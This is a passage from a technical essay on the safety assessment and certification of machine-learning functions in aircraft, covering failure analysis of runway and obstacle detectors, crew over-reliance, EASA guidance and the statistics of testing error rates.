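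| Snow on the runway but not on the taxiway, a condition absent from training | Taxiway outlined | Guidance leads to the taxiway | Low, unless a monitor reacts to unfamiliar images | Collect or simulate partly cleared airports, or exclude them from the ODD |
| Tampering with data or scene | Taxiway outlined only in circumstances that someone else chose | As above | Low | Control who can change the data, trace its origin and compare it with a protected copy |

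The outline of the taxiway is much the same in most of the rows, but the tests differ. In the row on labels, testing can miss the labelling mistake if the test set contains it too, because each outline of the taxiway is then scored as a success.

Whether a failure can be detected depends more on the rest of the aircraft than on the model. Suppose an aeroplane is lined up with a taxiway 180 metres to the side of the runway. The operational design domain that Bougacha and colleagues use allows the aeroplane to be up to 3° to either side, measured from the runway threshold. The aeroplane stays inside that limit until it is 3.4 kilometres from the threshold (180 ÷ tan 3°), which is about 48 seconds away at 140 knots. A check that only tests whether the aeroplane is within the approach cone would not detect the error before then, and it would need a position source independent of the camera. Direct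 comparison with a good satellite position would reveal the 180-metre error much earlier, but it doesn't help if the camera is meant to replace satellite navigation when that fails.

Examining a model's internal signals gives another kind of evidence, though this method can also miss problems. Valentin and colleagues broke down their runway model's internal signals into 512 recurring patterns. They classed a pattern as content if it was active about equally often in images from four sources, and as style if it was active mostly in images from one or two. About 82% of the weight in the model's final step fell on content patterns, which they take as evidence that the model relies more on runway structure than on a simulator's color palette.

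That measure could expose the X-Plane problem. It would probably not expose the taxiway problem, because taxiways appear in all four sources. The content patterns that Valentin and colleagues show include threshold markings, which distinguish runways from taxiways. They also include tarmac edges, which are common to both, and a model that relied entirely on those edges could get an excellent score. The measure also failed to separate their good model from a worse one trained without pretraining, which had a median error of 3.2 pixels but a content share of 80%, statistically indistinguishable from the good model's 82%.

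### Bottom-up and top-down analysis

The taxiway table is close to a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail and trace the effects upwards. This method is awkward to apply to a learned model because a single weight can't be judged right or wrong on its own. Engineers therefore treat the whole model as one part and its wrong outputs as the failure modes. This makes the analysis manageable, but it can leave out problems that occur while the output is right.

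For example, a detector might outline the left of two parallel runways perfectly when the aeroplane has clearance to land on the right one. Valentin and colleagues met this problem in their data. About 64% of their images come from airports with parallel runways, and nothing in such an image says which runway the pilot wants. They painted a small coloured block in the corner of the image, red for left, blue for right and green for centre. Without that block the model would have had to guess, and an FMEA that asked only whether the outline matched a runway would have found nothing wrong. (The block does not help with taxiways. If an airport has one runway and a parallel taxiway, there is no left or right runway to indicate.)

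Top-down analysis, such as the functional hazard assessment, starts with the harm. It can include "the aeroplane lands on an occupied taxiway" even if no one has considered how cameras might contribute to it.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a top-down method that also covers accidents in which no part failed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes its steps. Analysts define the losses to avoid, draw the system as a set of controllers and feedback paths, identify unsafe control actions, and work out scenarios that could lead to those actions. A control action can be unsafe because it is missing, is harmful in the circumstances, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or not long enough.

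An analyst applying STPA to the landing aid treats guidance towards a taxiway as a harmful control action, then asks what feedback would let the pilot notice it. If the display shows only a steering cue and not the outlined strip, the pilot has no such feedback. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis, found a similar gap on the ground, where flight controllers could not tell that another aircraft had left its flight plan and so could issue a clearance in error.

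The same study claims that traditional methods such as FMEA place people outside the system and treat them mainly as a defence against hardware failures. This is slightly overstated for the aviation process as a whole, since severity classes already take crew workload into account. But the criticism applies to the taxiway table, where no row mentions what the pilot believes.

STPA has the opposite weakness. Its scenario may end with "the detector reports the wrong strip", but an analyst cannot learn from a diagram of controllers and feedback that this happens on wet concrete. Finding that out requires knowledge of the training data. The two methods work best together, because analysts can use the top-down analysis to identify which wrong outputs matter and the bottom-up analysis to work out what could make the model produce them.

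### Hazard contribution modes

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) proposes a classification that includes the hazardous outputs a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) tends to leave out. It has four modes, based on whether an output is accurate or erroneous and whether the developers would have expected it from validation results. The paper's examples mostly involve cars.

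| | Accurate but hazardous | Hazardous with an error |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | A lane-keeping system measures its distance correctly from lane markings that are no longer in force | Sensor errors add up, and the system places the lane boundary too far away |
| **Unexpected** | A drone banks left to avoid a head-on collision, as its training rewarded, though the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right | A detector with good average scores misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

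The definitions use separate limits for accuracy, the requirement and safety. For example, engineers might call a runway position accurate within 5 metres, while the requirement allows an error of 20 metres and anything beyond 15 metres is unsafe on a particular runway. A 10-metre error would then be inaccurate but harmless. A 17-metre error would meet the requirement but be unsafe, so the requirement is wrong. On a very narrow runway with a safe limit of 4 metres, a 4.5-metre error would be accurate but unsafe. A failure-mode list that counts only violated requirements would omit both the 17-metre and 4.5-metre errors.

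The distinction between expected and unexpected failure modes is less clear, because it reflects what the developers know as well as how the model behaves. Whether a missed pedestrian in dark clothing counts as expected depends on whether the team has tested dark clothing. Smith and colleagues keep the distinction because developers can often prevent expected modes through better data and training, but have to rely more on detection and recovery in operation for unexpected ones.

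They intend the modes for use alongside FMEA and describe the list as an incomplete guide to systematic thinking. They illustrate the modes with examples, but give no experimental evidence that analysts find more hazards with the four modes than without them. The accurate-but-hazardous column still seems worth having, because the parallel runways example would otherwise have no obvious place.

### Arguing that the list is complete

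A developer can make a list of outputs exhaustive by making its categories broad. For example, given an image with one runway, a runway detector either reports a runway or does not, and any position it reports is either within tolerance or outside it. If the list also covers timing and stated confidence, little can fall outside it. Agogino and colleagues similarly claim that the data categories they adopt for inputs cover the model's whole input space by construction.

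Such completeness is easy to achieve and correspondingly uninformative for the developer. "Position outside tolerance" includes the taxiway error even if nobody on the team has thought of taxiways, in which case nobody will test for it. One of the input categories is novelty data, the conditions that nobody listed, and naming that category does not help anyone find them. Developers need a list of causes before they can derive tests from it, and there is no broad set of causes that they could divide up in the same way.

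Developers argue indirectly that their list of wrong outputs is complete. They check that every failure condition from the top-down analysis connects to some wrong output, and that every wrong output connects to an effect or to a reason why it has none. They also compare the list with experience elsewhere. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes using a language model to draw candidate scenarios from aviation incident reports. Qualified analysts must review the scenarios, which earn no certification credit. Incident reports should be a good source for how people confuse taxiways with runways, but they are likely to be a poor source for errors peculiar to neural networks, which have been used very little in flight.

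In FAA report TC-26/20, Paul, Prince and colleagues assess a learned runway-alignment system at several levels to identify failure conditions that come from the nature of machine learning. They argue for the system's safety from stated premises, so a reviewer can challenge one of them, such as "the labels are correct", without having to think of a missing failure mode.

A second team can also make its own list without seeing the first. Suppose one team finds 30 causes, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team has found 60% of the first team's causes. If it has found 60% of all causes, there are 40 in total, and the two lists together contain 36. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the teams work independently and that every cause is equally easy to find, and neither is likely to be true. Engineers with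 similar training overlook similar things, which increases the overlap and makes the combined list look more complete than it is. Even a sound estimate would give only the number of missing causes, about four in this example, without identifying them or showing whether any could lead to an accident.

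## Assessing how much the aircraft relies on the function

The same error by a machine-learning function can be harmless or cause an accident, depending on how much the aircraft and its crew rely on the function. Suppose a camera system on a taxiing airliner fails to detect a baggage cart. If engineers are only recording the system's output for later study, the failure has no effect on the aircraft. If the output drives a cockpit warning and the pilots are looking outside, they will probably see the cart and stop anyway. But if they are reading a checklist because the warning has always come in time before, the airliner may hit the cart.

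Reliance is how much safe flight depends on the function's output being correct, given what else could catch an error or limit its effects. Engineers have to assess it separately for each installation, because a new display, a change in the crew's duties or a change to another system can alter it even if the model does not change.

### Following an error through the aircraft

To assess reliance, engineers trace each wrong output from the failure analysis through the aircraft until something stops it or it causes harm. They identify who or what uses the output and what action follows. They then work out how long the error can persist, what independent source could reveal it, and whether the crew has time to act, before judging how severe the effect could still be.

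A function that recommends a cruising altitude might suggest 41,000 feet when the aeroplane is too heavy to fly safely above 37,000. The pilot reads the suggestion, asks air traffic control for the climb and, if the controller agrees, sets the new altitude. The controller doesn't usually know the aeroplane's weight, so the controller's agreement doesn't show that the altitude is safe. But the flight management computer calculates its own maximum altitude, and a pilot who compares the two figures will notice the conflict. The bad advice stays on the display until the next update and the climb takes several minutes, so the pilot has time to compare them before or during the climb. If the pilot notices the conflict, the error causes some extra work and perhaps a slight loss of safety margin.

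Either of two small changes would undo this result. First, the developer could send the recommendation straight to the autopilot, so the aeroplane would start climbing before anyone had compared the two altitudes. Second, the learned function and the flight management computer could both use a weight that the crew typed in. A second source does not protect against errors it shares with the first, so if the crew entered 60 tonnes instead of 70, both altitudes would be too high and their agreement would reassure the pilot.

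Engineers also have to consider the function and the second source failing at the same time. A wrong altitude may have only a minor effect while the flight management computer works, but a more serious one when it doesn't.

### Gary Brown's proposal

Gary Brown, a principal safety engineer at Airbus, has proposed an approach to this problem called Certification Use Reliance (CURe). *Developing Safe AI Systems* (2024), the programme for a Safety-Critical Systems Club seminar in London, lists a talk by Brown whose title presents CURe as an "Aircraft Level view" of integrating machine learning under Part 21, the rules for approving aircraft designs. *Gary Brown*, a speaker profile from Avionics and Testing Innovations, lists talks on CURe from September 2023 onwards, including one in an FAA series. In October 2024 he gave a talk in Toulouse that applied CURe to detecting objects while taxiing.

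*Safe Integration of Machine Learning in Aircraft Platforms* (Brown, 2025) uses a similar case, a theoretical system in which a classifier trained by supervised learning checks camera images for obstacles while the aeroplane is on the ground and alerts the crew. The system is meant to reduce incursions and the resulting aircraft groundings and repair costs. Brown offers a method for reaching a comprehensive "Level of Confidence" in the development assurance of a machine-learning function, and discusses how that assurance will be relied on and monitored once the function is in operation.

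CURe is one engineer's proposal, not a regulation. Brown is technical secretary of G-34, SAE's committee on AI, but that does not make CURe the committee's position. The taxiing system is theoretical, so it provides no evidence about how airline crews would behave with it.

### The same camera in three installations

The taxiing case is useful for comparing installations because designers could connect the same camera to the aeroplane in several ways. The speeds, distances and severities below are illustrative and do not come from Brown.

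An airliner taxis at 20 knots, about 10 metres per second, towards an empty baggage cart. The system should give an alert 100 metres from the cart, about ten seconds before the aircraft would reach it. A pilot who takes three seconds to react covers 31 metres in that time. Braking at 2.5 metres per second squared takes another 21 metres, so the aircraft stops after 52 metres, 48 metres short of the cart.

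In the first installation the alert is advisory, and the pilots look outside as much as they did before. They would see the cart at 150 metres on a clear day. If the camera misses it, they stop anyway. If the camera reports a cart that isn't there, they see an empty taxiway and carry on.

The second installation has identical equipment, but the crew has come to depend on the alert. One pilot runs through a checklist while the other glances outside now and then. If the camera misses the cart and a pilot looks up with 40 metres to go, the aeroplane covers 31 metres before the brakes take effect and hits the cart at about 15 knots.

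The third installation brakes automatically. With a delay of half a second, the aeroplane stops in 26 metres, so the system can prevent collisions that a pilot could not. But it also brakes on false detections before anyone can check them, and the pilot can release the brakes only after they have come on. An unnecessary stop from 20 knots takes about four seconds, long enough for a standing flight attendant to fall. Braking during take-off would be far worse, so the designers would need to disable the function at high speed, and safety would then depend on that lockout too.

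| Error | Advisory alert | Alert that crews depend on | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed obstacle | Minor: the pilots see the cart and stop | Major: collision at taxiing speed, with possible injuries | Minor if the pilots still look out, major if they do not |
| False alert | No safety effect: the pilots look and carry on | Minor: the pilots may brake before looking | Major while taxiing; up to catastrophic during take-off if the lockout fails |
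| Unannounced loss of function | Minor: the crew has one safeguard fewer | Major: the crew gets no alert for any later obstacle | Minor if the pilots still look out, major if they do not |

These severities all assume an empty cart, and several would be higher for a fuel truck or another aeroplane. Pai's minor ratings for the "no entry" sign detector fit the advisory column, but they assume watchful pilots and would not hold if the crew had stopped watching.

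A missed obstacle and an unannounced loss of function can have the same severity, but the loss can last much longer because a failed detector gives no alert, just like a working one when there is no obstacle. If an aeroplane taxis 12 times a day and meets an obstacle once in 500 taxi runs, an average of about six weeks would pass before an alert was due, and nothing in normal operation would reveal the loss until then. A test before each flight would shorten that time to hours, provided that it tested the detector itself and not just whether the computer had power.

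The severities also affect whether the developer can get approval. If automatic braking could contribute to a catastrophic condition during take-off, EASA's initial ban on learned models at levels A and B might apply. If the same camera gave advisory alerts instead, it would need only level D.

### Whether the crew will catch the error

The advisory column depends on the pilots continuing to look outside. Suppose that pilots without a camera fail to notice one obstacle in 1,000 in time, and that the camera misses one in 100. If the misses are independent, the pilots and the camera both miss one obstacle in 100,000. That figure is already optimistic, because low sun can hide a cart from both.

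If, after a year of good alerts, the pilots overlook one in five of the obstacles that the camera misses, the combined figure becomes one in 500, twice as bad as having no camera. With these numbers, the camera makes taxiing safer only if the pilots notice more than nine in ten of the obstacles it misses.

There is good evidence that people become less watchful when they have a reliable automated aid. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment with a simulated flight task. People with a very reliable but imperfect aid monitored less well than people without one. They missed events that the aid had not pointed out, and they followed its advice even when valid instruments contradicted it. The participants were students, so the effect may not be the same size in airline crews.

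Professional pilots can also rely too much on automation. In July 2013 the crew of a Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco expected the autothrottle to hold their speed, but after the crew's own control inputs it was no longer doing so. The speed dropped from the intended 137 knots to about 103, the aeroplane struck a seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died. The autothrottle was conventional automation and had not malfunctioned, so this kind of over-reliance is not limited to machine learning. The cockpit displays showed both the autothrottle's mode and the falling speed, which is a reason not to count a display as a safeguard just because it shows the right information.

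Pilots can also trust a function too little. If obstacles appear on one taxi run in 500 and false alerts on one in 50, pilots will get about ten false alerts for every real one. They may then start ignoring all alerts, including real ones, and lose the benefit of the camera, even though engineers who assessed each false alert alone found no safety effect.

Developers can reduce false alerts by improving the model, but fewer false alerts give pilots more reason to depend on it. Crews are likely to keep their best lookout when the function is new and they do not yet trust it, so a simulator trial with first-time users would not show how well pilots keep a lookout once they rely on it. A more useful trial would let pilots use the function long enough to form habits, then disable it without telling them and count the obstacles they notice.

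In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that operators may over-trust or under-trust AI systems and warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. EASA is also moving over-reliance from its ethics objectives to its guidance on human factors, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. That seems the better place for it, because the engineers who design alerts and displays are the ones who can address it.

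### EASA's safety assessment

EASA's main guidance on these assessments is Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024. The paper requires developers to assess the safety of every system that contains machine learning and to address any risks the machine learning adds. The risk should be no higher than that of an equivalent traditional system. EASA describes the document as a first set of objectives, not as definitive guidance.

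The assessment starts with the usual functional hazard assessment, carried out in the context of the concept of operations. The crew's expected behaviour is thus part of the analysis from the start. The developer then sets safety objectives, sketches an architecture that could meet them and assigns assurance levels. After that come several steps specific to machine learning:

- choosing performance measures that also indicate how reliable the constituent is
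- dealing with inputs from outside the ODD
- identifying and classifying the sources of uncertainty
- listing the constituent's failure modes and the means of detecting each one

The developer uses these to derive safety requirements, including requirements for independence between parts. The developer must also state and validate the assumptions. One assumption in the taxiing case is that the pilots will see the obstacle without an alert, and the whole advisory column depends on it. Finally, the developer checks that the finished system meets the requirements.

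EASA distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data. If the training images include no orange traffic barriers, the developer can reduce epistemic uncertainty by adding some. Camera noise at dusk causes aleatory uncertainty, and some of it will remain however many images the developer collects. EASA deals with epistemic uncertainty through learning assurance, its planned actions for finding and correcting errors in the learning process, and wants developers to assess the effects of aleatory uncertainty at system level. However, a developer will never collect images of every type of obstacle. The reliance assessment should therefore also cover obstacles missing from the training data, because the crew or another system will have to deal with them.

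Developers must also examine how the model's outputs are processed, since later steps may filter out some errors and make the function more reliable than the model alone. They should also look for parts of the ODD where errors are unusually large. If the taxiing camera misses many carts at dusk, the developer could add protection or limit the function to daylight. Limiting it to daylight would remove the function when it is weakest, but crews used to alerts by day would have to remember that they won't get them in the evening.

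Claims of independence also need evidence. When developers duplicate a function to make it more reliable, EASA tells them to take care that reliability does improve, for example by checking that the errors of the two parts are uncorrelated. Two cameras feeding the same frozen model would protect against a broken lens, but the two outputs would probably be wrong together on an unfamiliar barrier.

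The assessment continues after approval. Developers must decide in advance what data to record, and set measures and thresholds to check that their design assumptions still hold. EASA gives the ODD as an example, but the same method could work for crew behaviour. If recordings showed that pilots braked before the alert in 90% of encounters in the first year but only 40% in the third, the assumption that they were keeping their own lookout would be doubtful.

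Alongside severity, EASA classifies systems by how much authority the user keeps. At Level 1 the system supports a person, who keeps full authority. At Level 2 it makes decisions or takes actions automatically, and the person can monitor it and intervene. At Level 3 the person has only limited oversight or is absent. An obstacle alert is Level 1, and automatic braking that the pilot can override would be at least Level 2. These levels don't measure how much pilots rely on a system. An alert that pilots double-check and one that they depend on are both Level 1, because the pilot is free to decide in both cases. In the taxiing case, most of the danger comes from reliance.

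In its conference paper, EASA wants the assurance effort to match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. It applies this to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need qualification (formal evidence that its output can be trusted) if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces. A pilot who glances out of the window between checklist items falls far short of that standard.

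### Should the model be judged by its role in the system?

The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* calls on regulators to evaluate machine learning by its role in the overall system instead of regulating the model itself. The Association, which represents US manufacturers, also argues that machine learning should not face higher safety requirements than conventional systems with the same risk profile.

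On severity, the taxiing case supports the Association, because nobody could judge how dangerous a missed cart is from the model alone. EASA's goal of no more risk than an equivalent traditional system is also close to the Association's. EASA and the Association differ over how much credit a developer should get for the way the parts are arranged.

Under the ordinary standards, a developer can sometimes assign a lower assurance level to redundant parts. For example, two independent parts developed to level C may together support a level B function, because the function fails only if both parts fail. In Issue 02, EASA rules out such reductions for items within a machine-learning constituent. Otherwise, a developer could get around the initial ban on level B by combining two level C models.

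A constituent therefore does not get a lower level merely because it is part of a larger system. Developers work from the system's functions down to each constituent and have to justify the level they assign there. Different constituents in one system may get different levels, but the items inside each one keep the level that the constituent needs. On this wording, where the developer draws the constituent's boundary can affect the model's level. A conventional radar check inside the constituent cannot lower that level, but if the check is outside, the developer may be able to use it, under the ordinary standards, to argue for a lower level for the constituent.

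EASA's caution seems right for two learned models. Engineers can support a claim that two conventional parts are independent by having different teams design them differently. But two networks trained on images from the same airports may both miss the same orange barrier, even if their architectures differ, and a lower level would then assume protection that doesn't exist. The rule is harder to defend when a model is paired with a radar, which fails for different reasons. The Association can fairly complain that a conventional image-processing program paired with the same radar might earn a reduction that the model cannot.

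The Aerospace Industries Association also claims that current certification is largely suitable for models that stay fixed after training. This is hard to reconcile with the AVSI project's finding that existing standards are not enough on their own. Still, the Association wants regulators to begin with lower-risk uses and adapt the rules as experience grows. EASA likewise intends to revisit its limits as it learns from experience.

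In June 2026, EASA (2026) released for comment a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance, extending it to advanced automation, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Binding rules are further behind. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI, which covers systems that assist people or work with them, was still awaiting the agency's responses to public comments. An aeroplane that taxis with nobody in the cockpit has no pilot to spot a cart that the camera misses, so it will hit the cart unless other equipment detects it.

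## Setting an acceptable error rate and testing whether the model meets it

Once engineers know what a wrong output could do to the aircraft, they have to decide how often the model may be wrong and test whether it stays within that limit. The arithmetic is simple, but the result can vary greatly depending on the assumptions.

### From the aircraft's target to the model's error rate

The safety assessment sets a target per flight hour for each failure condition, such as 10⁻⁵ for a major one. A model makes its errors on particular occasions, such as an approach to a runway or an encounter with an obstacle. Engineers call these occasions exposures, and they convert the hourly target as follows:

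allowed error per exposure = target per flight hour ÷ (exposures per flight hour × chance that an error leads to the failure condition)

Suppose the crew has come to depend on the taxiing camera, and the aeroplane makes one taxi run per flight hour and meets an obstacle on one run in 500, which gives 0.002 encounters per flight hour. Engineers assign half of the 10⁻⁵ target to the model and the other half to the camera, the computer and other causes. If the pilots overlook one in five of the obstacles that the model misses, the model can miss at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ (0.002 × 0.2), or 1.25%, of obstacles and stay within its share of the target.

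The camera in that example missed 1%, so it would pass, although it made taxiing twice as dangerous as taxiing without it. The target is loose here because obstacles are rare, and meeting it doesn't show that the function makes the aircraft safer. The developer also has to compare the aircraft's safety with and without the function.

A landing aid is relied on far more often. If flights last two hours and each ends in one approach, there are 0.5 approaches per flight hour. Half of the same target then allows 10⁻⁵ failure conditions per approach. If the crew and other systems miss one dangerously wrong position in 100, the model may give such a position on one approach in 1,000.

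The acceptable error rate also depends on whether engineers count images or approaches. A camera that takes ten images a second during a three-minute approach produces 1,800 images. If a single wrong image could cause the failure condition, the allowance of one in 1,000 approaches is equivalent to about one in 1.8 million images. If the guidance goes wrong only after several seconds of bad images, engineers should count approaches instead.

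### Three limits from a student thesis

Werner and colleagues note that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the methods for meeting EASA's objectives. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Torino written with Leonardo's helicopter division, is one of the few worked proposals for setting error limits. Dalla Corte applies the proposal to a hypothetical system that helps helicopter pilots line up with a runway. A neural network receives the last 12 seconds of flight data and predicts how far the helicopter's latitude and longitude will change over the next 10 seconds. The system then shows the pilot a correction towards the runway centreline.

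Dalla Corte's measure is the exceedance rate, the share of test samples in which the error is larger than a safety threshold. An average error can look good while a few errors are dangerous, whereas this measure counts only the errors that matter for safety. He sets three limits for a function whose wrong output would have major effects:

- **Global:** the exceedance rate over the whole test set must be at most 5%, minus a margin for the difference between test results and performance in service.
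- **Local:** in the conditions where the model does worst, such as dusk with poor visibility, the rate may rise to 7.5%.
- **Tolerance:** the safety threshold itself may not exceed what the operation can tolerate.

If the model exceeds the local limit under certain conditions, the developer must remove those conditions from the ODD or go back to development. For minor effects, the global limit is 10% and the local limit is 15%.

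Dalla Corte takes the tolerance from a navigation requirement of 0.3 nautical miles for approaches. Because latitude and longitude can both be wrong at once, he divides by √2 and rounds down to 0.2 nautical miles, or about 370 metres. After ten seconds, a helicopter flying at 120 knots and turning at 3 degrees per second is only about 160 metres from where straight flight would have taken it, so a predictor that ignored the turn completely would pass. With a threshold this wide, even a strict limit on how often errors may exceed it does little to ensure accurate predictions.

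A different weakness of the local limit is that Dalla Corte applies no statistical margin to it. In one of Dalla Corte's illustrations, 96 samples come from nights with visibility below one kilometre. About five of them, or 4.8%, are exceedances, which is within the limit, but with so few samples the true rate could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. Dalla Corte omits the margin partly because adding samples of rare conditions would make the data set less representative. A developer could avoid that problem by collecting a separate test set for each rare condition.

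The percentages are not derived from an hourly target. Dalla Corte applies the usual 10⁻⁵ per flight hour only to random hardware failures. He describes his 5% figure as ambitious but achievable, to be combined with monitors, fallback functions and human oversight. He leaves the conversion to flight hours for future work. It is difficult because, under his formulas, the result depends heavily on how many exceedances in a row cause a failure. A model that produces five outputs a second produces 18,000 an hour. If 5% of them exceed the threshold and a single exceedance causes a failure, failure within the hour is practically certain. If failure takes ten independent exceedances in a row, the probability of failure within the hour is below 2 × 10⁻⁹.

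### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose engineers test a landing aid on n independent approaches and it makes no dangerous errors. If its true error rate per approach is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the largest p that could still plausibly have produced this result. To find it, engineers set the chance to 5% and solve for p. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the limit is about 3/n. To support a rate of 10⁻⁵, engineers need about 300,000 approaches without an error.

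For scale, Xwing, a company developing autonomous aircraft, ran a cargo airline with more than 400 flights a week (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*). As before, the table assumes that flights last two hours and that the model is allotted half the target.

| Severity | Wrong positions that nothing else catches | Allowed error per approach | Error-free approaches needed | Time at 400 flights a week |
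|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 8 weeks |
| Major | 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 17 months |
| Major | All | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 14 years |
| Hazardous | All | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 1,400 years |

The top row looks easy because it assumes that the crew and other systems catch 99 wrong positions in 100. By the same rule, demonstrating this requires about 300 wrong positions, all of them caught. A model good enough to pass its own test will produce very few, so engineers have to insert false positions, which may be easier to spot than the model's real errors.

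A model also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A landing aid with a true error rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, half the limit in the third row, would complete 300,000 approaches without an error only 22% of the time. At a tenth of the limit, it would succeed 74% of the time. Engineers can plan a longer test that permits a few errors, but permitting one error raises the required number of approaches to about 474,000, and permitting two raises it to about 630,000.

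Engineers have to set the test plan before they see the results. If they test ten unacceptable versions of a model, each on fresh data, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reusing the same test data is worse, because developers start fitting the model to it. Durand and colleagues propose that a separate certification team hold the test set, run each model on it and return only the results. If a model fails, the certification team may tell the developers what general kind of image caused errors but may not hand over the images.

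The 3/n rule does not apply to a test with many errors. For those, engineers can use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an error rate measured on n independent samples is likely to be from the true one:

P(|measured rate − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For a margin ε of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(40) ÷ (2 × 0.01²), or 18,445 samples after rounding up. If the model is wrong on 3% of them, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the true error rate is between 2% and 4%. Dalla Corte allows only one chance in 10,000 that the margin is too small, which raises the required sample size to 49,518.

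Because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true error rate, it requires far more samples than necessary when errors are rare. A margin of 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence would take about 18 billion samples, compared with 300,000 under the zero-failure rule. The inequality suits error-rate limits of a few per cent, such as those in the thesis.

### Images from the same flight

All these formulas assume independent samples, and camera images are rarely independent. Suppose a detector misses the runway in 1% of images, and the landing aid fails only if it misses ten images in a row. The measured miss rate alone doesn't determine how likely that failure is. The probability is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, if the misses are independent, but 10⁻² if a miss in one image always means a miss in all ten.

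The real chance of ten misses in a row depends mostly on causes that last for the whole sequence of images. For example, glare might blind the camera on one approach in 1,000, while random misses affect another 0.9% of images. The miss rate per image is still about 1%, but the chance of missing all ten is about 10⁻³, almost all of it from glare. Engineers would learn more from measuring how often glare occurs than from measuring the miss rate per image more precisely.

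A test set is also less informative when its samples depend on one another. Durand and colleagues reserved 3,488 images for the final test of a runway detector. If the detector made no errors on them and the images were independent, the upper limit on its error rate would be about 0.09% per image. But the images come from only nine flights. If each flight had one approach and the detector made no errors on any of them, the upper limit would be 28% per approach.

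For evidence about single images, the effective sample size usually lies between these extremes. Statisticians estimate it by dividing the number of samples by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of samples in each group and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group. With about 388 images per flight and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,488 images provide as much evidence as about 88 independent ones.

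Dalla Corte's trajectory predictor has the same problem, more severely. Its input is a window of 60 readings, and if it makes a new prediction after each reading, consecutive inputs share 59 of them. He lists correlation over time among the sources of uncertainty and asks developers to analyse it, but the calculation that gives a tiny probability for ten exceedances in a row does not account for it.

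Developers can reduce dependence between images by collecting fewer from each approach and flying more approaches, at different airports and in different weather. They also need to put all images from one landing in either the training set or the test set, as Durand and colleagues did, or a model can score well by memorizing that landing. The Xwing team trained on every airport its aircraft were expected to use, including alternates, because a familiar runway is easier to detect. That choice is sensible for a cargo airline with a fixed network, but the measured error rate applies only to that network.

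### Bounds calculated from the training data

Test data are expensive, and developers already have a much larger set of training data. They cannot put the training error directly into Hoeffding's inequality, because they chose the model for its low error on those examples. A generalisation bound corrects for that choice by giving an upper limit on how much worse the model could be on new data from the same conditions, based on the amount of training data and a measure of how flexible the model is.

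The simplest bound depends on the number of models, M, that training could have produced. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for all M models at once, which increases the margin to √(ln(2M/δ) ÷ 2n), where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong.

The earlier brake-warning network has seven adjustable numbers. If the computer stores each in 32 bits, there are 2²²⁴ possible networks. With a million independent landings and δ at 0.05, the margin is 0.9 percentage points. This margin is useful, but if fewer than 0.9% of landings leave only the left brake hot, the bound is correct despite that network's fault.

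A network with a million parameters has 2^(32,000,000) possible versions, so the same million examples give a margin of 333 percentage points. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, the bound doesn't rule out any error rate. The developer would need about 110 billion examples to reduce the margin to one percentage point.

Better methods avoid counting every possible network, and Dalla Corte mentions two families of them. Rademacher complexity measures how well a type of model can fit random labels, and PAC-Bayes bounds depend on how far training moved the model from assumptions fixed in advance. Both can give much tighter bounds, but large networks can often fit random labels almost perfectly, which makes Rademacher complexity uninformative for them.

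Task 2 of EASA's MLEAP project covered guarantees of generalisation. Belkacem and colleagues started from a classification of bounds in the first joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean. They added newer methods, compared a selection on miniature models with small data sets, and then applied those methods to the project's aviation cases. The bounds for moderately sized networks were precise enough to support confidence that test performance would persist, but those for deep networks were inconclusive.

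Belkacem and colleagues also found that a bound's behaviour depended on the model's architecture, so a result from one method was hard to extend to others. They warn that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who used such a measure to choose between two models would tend to pick the worse one.

These results support using bounds for small networks with a few numerical inputs, such as those for collision avoidance. For a camera-based detector, a developer will usually get a tighter limit on the error rate from a separate test set. Neither method helps if the data do not represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate.

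### Estimating the rate from fewer tests

Durand and colleagues tried to estimate a runway detector's failure probability without testing it on tens of thousands of approaches. Their requirement, for a level C function, was a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴ per approach. They used Bayesian safety validation, an algorithm that runs the detector on simulated images and uses each result to estimate the chance of failure in nearby conditions too.

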